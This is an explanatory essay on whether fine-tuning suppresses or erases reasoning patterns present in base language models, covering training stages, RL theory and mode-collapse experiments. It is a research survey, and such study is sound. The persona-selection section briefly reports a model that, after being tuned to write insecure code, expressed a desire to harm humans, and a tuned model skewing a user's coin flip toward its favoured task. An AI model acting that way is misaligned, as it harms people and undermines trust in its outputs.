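# Do base language models already contain reasoning patterns that fine-tuning removes?

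## What base models are and what fine-tuning could remove

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the tokens so far. A program draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers build assistants from such a network in two broad phases. They first train it to continue text of nearly every kind, which produces a base model. They then adjust the same network until it answers questions and solves problems the way they want. This second phase is called post-training or, loosely, fine-tuning, and its product is a tuned model.

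Pretraining text shows people working through problems in many ways, including guessing and checking, asking for missing details, arguing, and abandoning an approach halfway. A fine-tuned assistant mostly gives direct, orderly answers. Fine-tuning may have removed the other patterns from the network, or they may still be there but rarely be used.

### How developers train a model

During pre-training, a model learns to predict how a document continues from its beginning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists books, news articles, code and forum conversations as typical documents. To predict well, the model must learn some of the procedure that produced the text. If a document contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution, the model needs the algorithm for multiplying long numbers to continue it correctly.

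Outsiders can inspect the whole training mix for Olmo 3, a family of open models led by the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens from 3.9 billion documents. Web pages supply 76 per cent of the tokens, academic PDFs nearly 14 per cent, program code about 7 per cent, mathematical web pages 2.6 per cent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04 per cent. This variety of sources, authors, genres and ways of working is called data heterogeneity.

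The next stage is mid-training, a late part of pre-training that uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. For Olmo 3, it covers 100 billion tokens, with extra weight on mathematics, code and question answering. A further stage trains the network to handle long documents. The developers call the result a base model only after this stage.

Post-training has three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses and train the model to give each token in them a higher probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT on examples that answer instructions is called instruction tuning. SFT uses the same calculation as pre-training, but on a much narrower range of text.

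Preference optimisation starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the preferred ones score higher. The language model π then trains towards the objective that Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, sets out:

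$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty, scaled by β, that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the SFT model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective using the labelled pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

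Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs tests on code. The basic reward depends only on the outcome, so a correct response that explores four approaches gets the same reward as one that goes straight to the answer.

Olmo 3 Think, the family's reasoning model, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Olmo 3 RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RLVR. Releases like these are valuable because the three methods may affect reasoning differently, and comparing only a base model with a fully tuned one doesn't separate their effects.

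### One prompt, several continuations

Take the prompt "What is the sum of the first 100 odd numbers?" Nothing in plain next-token training marks this line as a request. It could stand in many sorts of document, and a base model might continue it as any of them:

- On a forum, the poster adds that they tried small cases and got 1, 4 and 9, so they suspect squares but cannot see why. Someone replies by asking whether they have tried drawing the numbers as layers around a square.
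- In a textbook, the word "Solution" follows, then the remark that the nth odd number is 2n − 1, then a tidy derivation that ends at 10,000.
- On a worksheet, the next line asks for the sum of the first 100 even numbers, and the one after that asks something else again. No answer ever comes.

A tuned model answers at once: 10,000, because the first n odd numbers add up to n².

The continuations above are invented, but real ones look much the same. In the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), Ministral-3-8B-Base continues the prompt "List three causes of World War I." as a page from a homework-help site, complete with user numbers and timestamps. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, tended to continue a request as if it were part of a worksheet. In *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI,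 says that a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might produce further requests, to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. Even a base model that answers the question may keep generating text afterward. In slides from the University of Washington (2026), one replies "Four" to "What is 2+2?", adds a remark about differentiating it, and then moves on to a physics question in Chinese.

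The forum continuation contains two kinds of reasoning that the direct answer lacks. The poster tries cases before settling on anything, which is exploratory reasoning (trying several approaches or actions before choosing one). The person replying asks for information before committing to an explanation, which is diagnostic reasoning, a category that also includes testing hypotheses and verifying steps. But the same base model also produces the useless worksheet from the same prompt, and it doesn't reliably explore when a problem requires it.

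### Present, rarer, erased

"Fine-tuning removes reasoning patterns" can mean quite different things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that a behaviour is present in the base model. Researchers can support it by sampling many responses from the model and finding the behaviour in at least one. They also need to show that the behaviour works. A model can easily imitate the sentence "let me check that", and if it never catches a mistake when it does so, it has learned only the phrase. If the behaviour appears only when the prompt includes several worked examples, those examples may have supplied it.

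The next claim is that tuning makes the behaviour rarer. Testing it requires comparing how often the base and tuned models show the behaviour, using the same problems, sampling settings and definition of the behaviour for both. This is difficult because the tuned model works in a chat format that may not suit the base model. A reader could also accept the first claim and reject this one, since training that rewards correct answers could well make some kinds of checking more common.

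The strongest claim is that fine-tuning destroys the ability. A low rate of the behaviour in the tuned model cannot establish this, and neither can a rate of zero in a finite sample, because 300 responses without an instance are still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 100. Evidence has to come from trying to bring the behaviour back, for example by writing its first sentence and having both the base and tuned models continue. If the base model completes the behaviour and the tuned model fails to, across many different starts, there is a serious case that tuning destroyed the ability.

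A behaviour is *suppressed* if the tuned model rarely starts it but can still carry it out once started, and *erased* if the tuned model can no longer carry it out even then.

### Starting a behaviour and completing it

The difference between suppression and erasure has a simple expression in probabilities. Call the first few tokens of a response its opening and the rest its continuation. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, write the probability of a response as a product:

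$$p(\text{opening},\ \text{continuation}\mid\text{prompt}) = p(\text{opening}\mid\text{prompt})\times p(\text{continuation}\mid\text{prompt},\ \text{opening})$$

Suppose that a base model begins 20 per cent of its responses with "Let me try some small cases", and goes on to use small cases competently in half of those. The behaviour then appears by this route in 10 per cent of all responses (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). After fine-tuning, it appears in only 0.05 per cent. The tuned model may have suppressed the behaviour, using the opening in only 0.1 per cent of responses but continuing as competently as before (0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005). Or it may have almost lost the behaviour, using the opening as often as before but continuing competently only 0.25 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.0005). Counting how often the behaviour appears can't distinguish between these two cases.

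In prefilling, the researcher writes the opening and lets the model continue, without changing the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This holds the first of the two factors fixed, so the researcher can observe the second.

The method has limits. Most behaviours have many possible openings, and the total rate is a sum over all of them, so a failure after one opening leaves the others untested. A prefilled opening can also supply part of the reasoning, for example by naming the right method. Some behaviours begin late in a response. For example, a model may backtrack from a mistake on the third page, with no sign of this in its first words. The identity still holds in such cases, because the researcher can cut the response at any point and treat everything before the cut as the opening, but it is difficult to find the right place to cut.

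### Measuring variety and reach

Token entropy measures how open the choice of the next token is. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, define it at position t as

$$H_t=-\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p with the subscripts t and j is the probability of token j at that position. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero. If two tokens have half each, it is log 2, about 0.69. Sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities, changes the figure, so comparisons between models need the same temperature. Entropy also belongs to the position and not to the word that the program happens to draw there. "So" may be nearly certain in one sentence and one of many options in the next.

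Wang, Yu and colleagues call high-entropy positions forking tokens, because a response can branch there into different lines of reasoning. Often, though, the branches differ only in wording. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. A fall in entropy after tuning may therefore mean that the model has lost methods of reasoning, or only that its wording varies less. Output diversity, the degree to which responses to one prompt differ, is ambiguous in the same way unless the researcher specifies whether the difference is in wording, meaning or method.

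For problems with a checkable answer, the usual measure of reach is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n responses, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c correct ones:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick k responses out of n, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, pass@1 is 0.2. For k = 5 there are 252 picks, 56 of which contain no correct response, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that this method underestimates pass@k on average. Researchers compute pass@k for each problem and then take the mean. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out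 that the estimate assumes independent samples and an n that is reasonably large relative to k.

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a pass@1 of 0.001 and a pass@1000 of about 0.63. Pass@k with a small k measures what a user will normally get, and a larger k comes closer to measuring what the model can produce. Neither shows how the model reached its answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as a reasoned solution, and a model that has kept one method out of five can score as well as one that has kept all five.

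### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that tuning adds little new is older than today's reasoning models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) described tuning GPT-3 as a process that "unlocks" capabilities the model already had. It argued that tuning could teach the model little because it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data used in pre-training.

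In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this into the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training, while alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. They fine-tuned theirs on 1,000 examples, totaling about 750,000 tokens.

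If the hypothesis is right, it supports the claim of presence and is consistent with the claim of rarity, since a model that learns to use one subdistribution will use the others less. It doesn't support the claim of erasure, but it doesn't rule it out, because training that adds very little could still damage something.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the later dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Critics had taken the hypothesis to predict that a model's scores on a task would stop improving after a little tuning, and pointed to tasks where scores kept rising with more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They restate the hypothesis as the claim that, for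 many complex tasks, access to a pre-trained model makes that program drastically shorter. This version is more precise, but it concerns the score a model can reach, so it doesn't distinguish between two models that reach the same score by quite different reasoning.

The argument that post-training is too small to teach a model anything, or to make it lose anything, also no longer holds for Anthropic and OpenAI, even though compute is a crude measure of how much a network learns. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows an estimate of the two companies' combined compute by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Between early 2024 and the end of 2026, the share of pre-training falls from 67 to 7 per cent, and that of post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5 to 55 per cent.

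### "Base" models that have already seen reasoning traces

The training stages now overlap. About 8 per cent of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens are synthetic "thinking" text, much of it traces from models that had already been through post-training, and another 6 per cent are instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues included both to prepare the model for post-training. They formatted the instruction data with ordinary line breaks and left out the special chat markers, so the base model's output may not show that it was trained on instruction data.

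Other developers go much further. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of 1.15 trillion tokens, about 80 per cent of them synthetic. The mid-training corpus in *EngGPT2* (2026) consists only of samples in which an assistant's response contains a tagged reasoning trace. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a recipe that adds coding-agent records to mid-training, with plans to move reasoning and chat data there too.

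If a base model from 2025 or 2026 checks its work, it may have learned to do so from public text in which people check their own, or from a few billion tokens of another model's output. Mid-training text does shape how a base model reasons. Comparing such a model with its tuned version can also understate how much post-training as a whole has changed, because the base model has already had some of the tuning.

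According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, most "base" releases contain some instruction data. The company therefore released TrueBase, a checkpoint of its 400-billion-parameter model trained without instruction data and taken 10 trillion tokens into a 17-trillion-token run. TrueBase was probably not trained only on human writing, because the dataset for the full run includes over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, some of it made to teach reasoning.

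## Theory: why mixed text gives varied behaviour and why tuning concentrates it

A network that learns to predict text by millions of authors has to allow for all of them. The first line of a document rarely settles who wrote it or what kind of document it is, so the best prediction spreads its probability over the possibilities. Statisticians call this a mixture:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

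Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, and z is an unobserved source, such as an author, a genre or a character. The weight p(z | x) is the probability that the prompt comes from source z, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that text from that source continues the prompt with y. For the prompt about the first 100 odd numbers, z could be a forum thread, a textbook or a worksheet.

The weight on each source changes as the text grows. Suppose the forum starts with a weight of 0.1, the textbook with 0.5 and the worksheet with 0.4. Suppose also that "Let me try some small cases" opens 30 per cent of forum continuations, 2 per cent of textbook ones and no worksheet ones. After those words appear, the forum accounts for 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the textbook for 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so the forum's weight rises to 75 per cent. On this view, prefilling works because a few words can make an unlikely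 source the most likely one.

In these terms, suppression lowers the forum's weight and erasure damages its continuations. We can't tell from the equation which happens, because any probability distribution can be written as a mixture in many ways. *R$^2$A* (2026) splits a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and carrying it out, and presents the split as a functional description that doesn't require separate modules in the network. We need evidence that something like these sources exists in the network and that tuning mostly changes their weights.

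### The persona selection model

The fullest current statement of this claim is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their z is a persona, meaning a real person, fictional character or AI system that the network has learned to simulate. Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas. Post-training then supplies evidence about one particular character, the Assistant, whose side of the dialogue the network predicts. Each training example raises the weight of hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted the response, and lowers the weight of those that predicted something else. For a set of examples D, the idealised version of this is Bayes' rule:

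$$p(z\mid D)\propto p(z)\prod_{i}p(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

This kind of evidence accumulates quickly. If each example is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under another, 20 examples change the odds in favour of the first by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

This theory explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, its outputs also expressed a desire to harm humans. When others trained a model to use archaic bird names, its outputs also gave the number of US states as 38. Someone who writes insecure code in answer to an ordinary request is more likely to want to harm people, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to say that there are 38 states. The broader change in behaviour disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, as expected if the code is then no longer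 evidence of malice.

Tuned models can still continue text from sources other than assistant dialogue. Without any chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continues "Please write me a poem about cats" as a fragment of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for program code. Marks and colleagues report that tuned models' continuations outside dialogues generally look very similar to those of base models. This supports the view that tuning suppresses other patterns rather than erasing them, though producing a plausible notebook file doesn't show that a model can still do competent exploratory reasoning.

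Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains, and they don't rule out that post-training teaches new capabilities. For example, no persona in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools. They also consider the stricter view that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning the base model on new evidence somewhat too strong. In one experiment, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours and a harmful one. Sonnet 4.5 continues the message with the outcome that leads to the favoured task 88 per cent of the time and the outcome that leads to the harmful task 1 per cent of the time, while its base model usually gives the two about equal probability. Since the coin flip is in the user's text, a change in the Assistant's character alone shouldn't affect the predicted outcome. Marks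 and colleagues think the case for treating post-training as merely eliciting existing capabilities may weaken as developers scale up post-training, although they didn't notice this happening in 2025.

Which reasoning patterns become rare depends on the examples and rewards used in tuning. Knowing the Assistant's character isn't enough to predict this, because a helpful, knowledgeable Assistant could solve a problem by derivation or by trial and error.

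### How supervised fine-tuning changes the spread

If 70 per cent of the SFT examples for some type of prompt answer directly and 30 per cent ask a question first, the model that fits them best does each in the same proportion. SFT therefore reproduces the variety in its data, and it narrows a model's behaviour when the examples are less varied than the base model's own output.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this. Mode collapse means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical responses. Depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be less varied than the target data or more varied, and SFT can bring them closer to the target in either case. In practice, developers tend to pick tidy, helpful answers as training examples, so the target itself is narrow.

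However, most datasets contain only one response per prompt, so the best fit to the data gives that response all the probability. The model keeps the 70–30 split only if it generalises across similar prompts, and many passes over a small dataset make this less likely.

### The optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning

RLHF maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. For a single prompt, this objective has an exact solution:

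$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. Training with this objective therefore moves the model towards a fixed target, and we can work out the target's shape in advance from the reference model, the rewards and β.

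Suppose that the reference is a base model with three types of response to some prompt, and that β is 0.1:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.60 | 0.5 | 148 | 89 | 0.013 |
| Derivation | 0.30 | 1.0 | 22,026 | 6,608 | 0.987 |
| Asks a question | 0.10 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 0.0001 |

A sample of 100 responses from the base model will almost certainly include at least one question (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99997). After tuning, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If β were 1 instead of 0.1, the tuned probabilities would be about 0.51, 0.42 and 0.06, and questions would still be easy to find.

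If all questions earn the same reward, tuning doesn't change how a question continues once it has started. Say that half of the base model's questions ask for a missing number and half ask what the user has already tried. Both halves get the same factor of 7.4, so the split is still even after tuning. Tuning has only suppressed questions, to about one response in 9,000. If one kind of question earned 0.4 and the other 0.2, the odds between them would shift by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the questions would become less varied.

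Training also can't adjust each response's probability separately in a real network, because the same weights produce all of them. Training that makes one opening rare may therefore disrupt the text the model would produce after it. The formula gives reason to expect that tuning suppresses reasoning patterns, but tuning could still erase them.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the ratio between two responses to explain why the target is so often concentrated:

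$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

The odds between two responses change exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of weak regularisation, the half-point gap between the derivation and the direct answer multiplies the odds by e⁵⁰⁰, a number with more than 200 digits. When two responses earn equal rewards, as any two correct answers do in basic RLVR, the odds stay the same as in the reference model. If the base model uses one correct method 100 times as often as another, so does the optimal model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings the objective itself favours a single region of high-reward responses, and that a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to that optimum.

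*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the optimum, and describes this as avoiding mode collapse. This result and the earlier one are both correct. The question in the table keeps a probability of 0.0001, which satisfies the theorem but is too small to help anyone who samples the model only a few times. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term, with the KL penalty only opposing it. This fits the difference between β = 0.1 and β = 1 in the example.

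### Raters who prefer familiar text

In RLHF the rewards come from human preferences, and these may themselves favour what the base model already does most. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and call the effect on preference data typicality bias. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

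where r_true is the response's real usefulness and ε is noise. The base model's log-probability stands in for typicality. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the response that a base model found more probable was also rated more helpful. The more probable response did tend to have the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base.

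Put this reward into the formula for the optimum, and the typicality term becomes a power of the base probability:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If all three types of response in the earlier example were equally useful, tuning without the bias would leave their base probabilities at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With the bias, and with α equal to β, the exponent on the base probability is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the rare response loses most of its share even though it is as useful as the others.

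The HelpSteer result is decent evidence for this kind of bias, but the size of the bias is harder to determine. The pairs matched on correctness but not on clarity, so part of α may reflect a reasonable preference for text that is easier to follow. Zhang and colleagues also estimated α from log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so one can't insert 0.57 into it directly. The argument doesn't apply to basic RLVR, which uses no human ratings.

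### What sampling adds

RLVR can concentrate a model's behaviour in its own way. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies RLVR with the KL penalty set to zero, which makes the objective just the total probability of correct responses. A model that always gives the same correct solution and one that spreads its probability evenly over 20 correct solutions both get the maximum score, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

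A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws a group of K responses to each prompt. It makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. Suppose K is 8 and the model solves a problem by derivation with probability 0.4 and by a small-cases argument with probability 0.01. A group then contains 3.2 derivations on average, and 92 per cent of groups contain no small-cases argument. Every correct response gets equal credit, so derivations receive about 40 times as much total reinforcement as small-cases arguments. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a method that is absent from the group tends to become less probable when another becomes more probable, and the next group is then even less likely to contain it. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change in the log-odds between two correct methods is proportional to the difference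 in their probabilities, so the gap widens faster as it grows.

GRPO can collapse onto one output even when it starts from equal probabilities. In a toy environment with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues found that it collapsed onto whichever one happened to come up more often. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified choice among a finite set of options, both GRPO and the older REINFORCE algorithm end with all the probability on one option if there is no KL penalty.

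According to Lochab and colleagues, a method whose probability is far below 1/K gets effectively no training signal and cannot recover. This claim may be too strong for a real language model, because a method that is rare on one problem may be common on another, and training on the second problem can raise the method's probability everywhere.

GRPO is more likely to suppress asking the user a question than to suppress a rare correct method. A response that ends with a question contains no final answer, so a basic checker marks it wrong, and GRPO lowers its probability whenever it appears alongside a correct response.

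### Selecting among learned strategies

If tuning mostly shifts weight among sources, its results should depend on which sources the model already had. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve*, where they controlled the available strategies. They wrote arithmetic problems in which scrambled symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10, so that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, couldn't use the mathematics it had already learned. Evaluation problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result, while inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation, and backward reasoning undoes them from the end, which suits inversion.

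After SFT on forward examples alone, the model solved nearly all the evaluation problems but only 60 to 65 per cent of the inversion problems. With backward examples alone, it solved nearly all the inversion problems and 55 to 60 per cent of the evaluation problems. A model trained on both strategies used one or the other at random and solved about 80 per cent of all problems.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then applied RLVR with longer problems. The model with both strategies learned to match the strategy to the problem and solved at least 95 per cent of each type. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60 per cent overall and the backward-only model at about 50 per cent, and neither developed the strategy it lacked.

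When 90 per cent of the RLVR problems were evaluation problems, forward reasoning rose to about 90 per cent of responses, and accuracy stayed near perfect on the whole mix. Backward reasoning became much rarer without any loss of ability. But it still earned rewards on the remaining inversion problems, so we can't infer from this result what happens to a strategy that training never rewards.

After RLVR, the model also made fewer mistakes once it had chosen the right strategy, though this accounted for less of the improvement than the change in how often it chose each strategy. In separate experiments, Chen (2025) found in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* that RLVR favoured the patterns with the highest success rates, while the success rate within each pattern stayed mostly stable.

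### Can reinforcement learning leave the base model's support?

The forward-only model's failure suggests a general limit. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies each reference probability by some factor, so an output with zero probability stays at zero. Training on a model's own samples has the same limit, since it can't reward a response that never appears. On this argument, RLVR can only redistribute probability among responses that the base model could already produce.

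Taken literally, the limit excludes almost nothing. A language model gives hardly anything a probability of exactly zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) accept in *The Invisible Leash?*. The final step of the network, the softmax function, gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response that the generation rules permit is within the support.

However, positive probabilities can be very small. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured gaps of more than 14 nats between options that should have been equally likely. A gap that size makes one option more than 1.2 million times (e¹⁴) as probable as another at a single token, and a line of reasoning may need several unlikely tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore replace exact support with empirical support, the set of questions for which a model produces at least one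 correct response in a fixed number of samples. This measure is practical but has limited resolution, since 8,192 failures without a success establish, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

At the optimum, tuning can greatly increase tiny probabilities. Suppose correct responses earn 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the optimal model solves it 96 per cent of the time. If the base model solves it once in a million, the optimal model solves it about 2 per cent of the time, which is enough to find a solution in a few dozen samples.

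Training can reinforce a solution only after the model has sampled it. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts and makes eight attempts per visit to a problem, the first success will take about 125,000 visits on average. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove a related limit for algorithms that learn by sampling from a pre-trained model. The model's coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to near-optimal responses, sets a lower bound on the running time of every algorithm in their framework. Poor coverage therefore makes a solution slow to find, and a finite training run may never find it.

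Wu and colleagues found that ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with unusually long RLVR training, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already been tuned, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLVR and can't show what the earlier tuning removed. Some questions will also count as gained or lost by chance, because a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one set of samples and not in another.

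Wu and colleagues prove that if every correct response earns the same reward, the ideal optimum multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor, which is at least 1. The chance of at least one success in k samples therefore never falls at this optimum. Any real loss must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the finite groups that GRPO samples or the weights that different problems share.

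Whole responses may also be the wrong unit for judging which solutions training can find. A solution with ten steps, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of one in ten billion, yet each step is easy to find from the one before. Foster and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, an algorithm that explores over several turns needs good coverage only of individual tokens rather than complete responses.

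## Observations of pre-training: when reasoning behaviours appear and where they come from

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already samples, then what a base model can do matters a good deal. Developers of open models publish checkpoints, copies of the network saved at various points in training. Researchers can look for a behaviour in each checkpoint and, where the training text is also public, try to trace it to a source. Most of this work concerns reflection, a form of diagnostic reasoning that involves going back over some reasoning and correcting it.

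### Correcting planted errors

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI tested whether partly trained models could recover from a mistake in a chain of thought, the written working that leads to an answer. They used 40 checkpoints from the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The checkpoints had been trained on between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens, and none had reached mid-training.

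Two of the six tasks were sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and a cleaned-up version called GSM8K-Platinum. BIG-Bench Hard contains verbal, logical and mathematical puzzles, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. The last two tasks, both from CruxEval, use short Python functions. In one, the model predicts a function's output, and in the other, it finds an input that produces a given output.

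For the mathematics problems, Shah and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each correct solution as a small program, introduce an error, and turn the result back into prose. They used seven kinds of error: a wrong starting quantity ("8 × 2 = 16 apples" where the problem has eight), a mistake in the first or last calculation, a missing first or last step, and a pointless step near the beginning or the end. They discarded any version that still reached the right answer. GSM8K's 1,319 problems yielded 9,070 flawed solutions. The model under test then received the question, the flawed solution and the word "Wait,", and continued from there.

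In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and task, the model corrected at least one planted error. One correction is easy to achieve on a test with hundreds or thousands of items, but accuracy also rose with training. Its correlation with the logarithm of training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) averaged 0.76 across the tasks. This figure pools three model sizes, so it mixes the effects of more text and a larger network. Among six finished Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones also did better. Some corrections came very early, such as when a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, about 5 per cent of the way through its main training run, continued "Wait," with "we forgot the cow!" and a new answer.

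To find out how much the word itself contributed, Shah and colleagues compared it on GSM8K-Platinum with adding nothing and with adding "Wait, I made a mistake". Models recovered from more errors as training went on even with nothing added. "Wait," raised accuracy further, to a level that fits a simple formula:

$$a_{\text{Wait}}=e\,a_{\text{mistake}}+(1-e)\,a_{\text{none}}$$

Here e is how often the model openly acknowledges an error after "Wait,". Its accuracy is a_mistake after the full admission, and a_none with nothing added and no acknowledgement. If a checkpoint acknowledges an error 40 per cent of the time and the two accuracies are 50 and 10 per cent, its accuracy after "Wait," should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. Further pre-training made the model acknowledge errors more often after the same cue, which raised e.

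Without intervention, after misleading working, the models tended to give the matching wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. One would expect this of a text predictor, since a document with a mistake in the middle usually ends with the answer that follows from the mistake. The gap between the two probabilities narrowed during training and almost disappeared at some 32-billion-parameter checkpoints.

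Every solution in these tests contains an error, so a model that always wrote "I made a mistake" after "Wait," would score perfectly on acknowledgement without having detected anything. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, controlled for this. They took partial solutions, planted an arithmetic error in one copy of each, left the other copy correct, and let the model continue both with no cue. The base version of Olmo 3 7B wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1 per cent of the cases with an error and 19.9 per cent of those without, so its "wait" does depend on whether something is wrong. However, this base model had already seen other models' reasoning traces in mid-training. After RLVR the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent, so here tuning made a kind of checking more common.

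### Checking their own work

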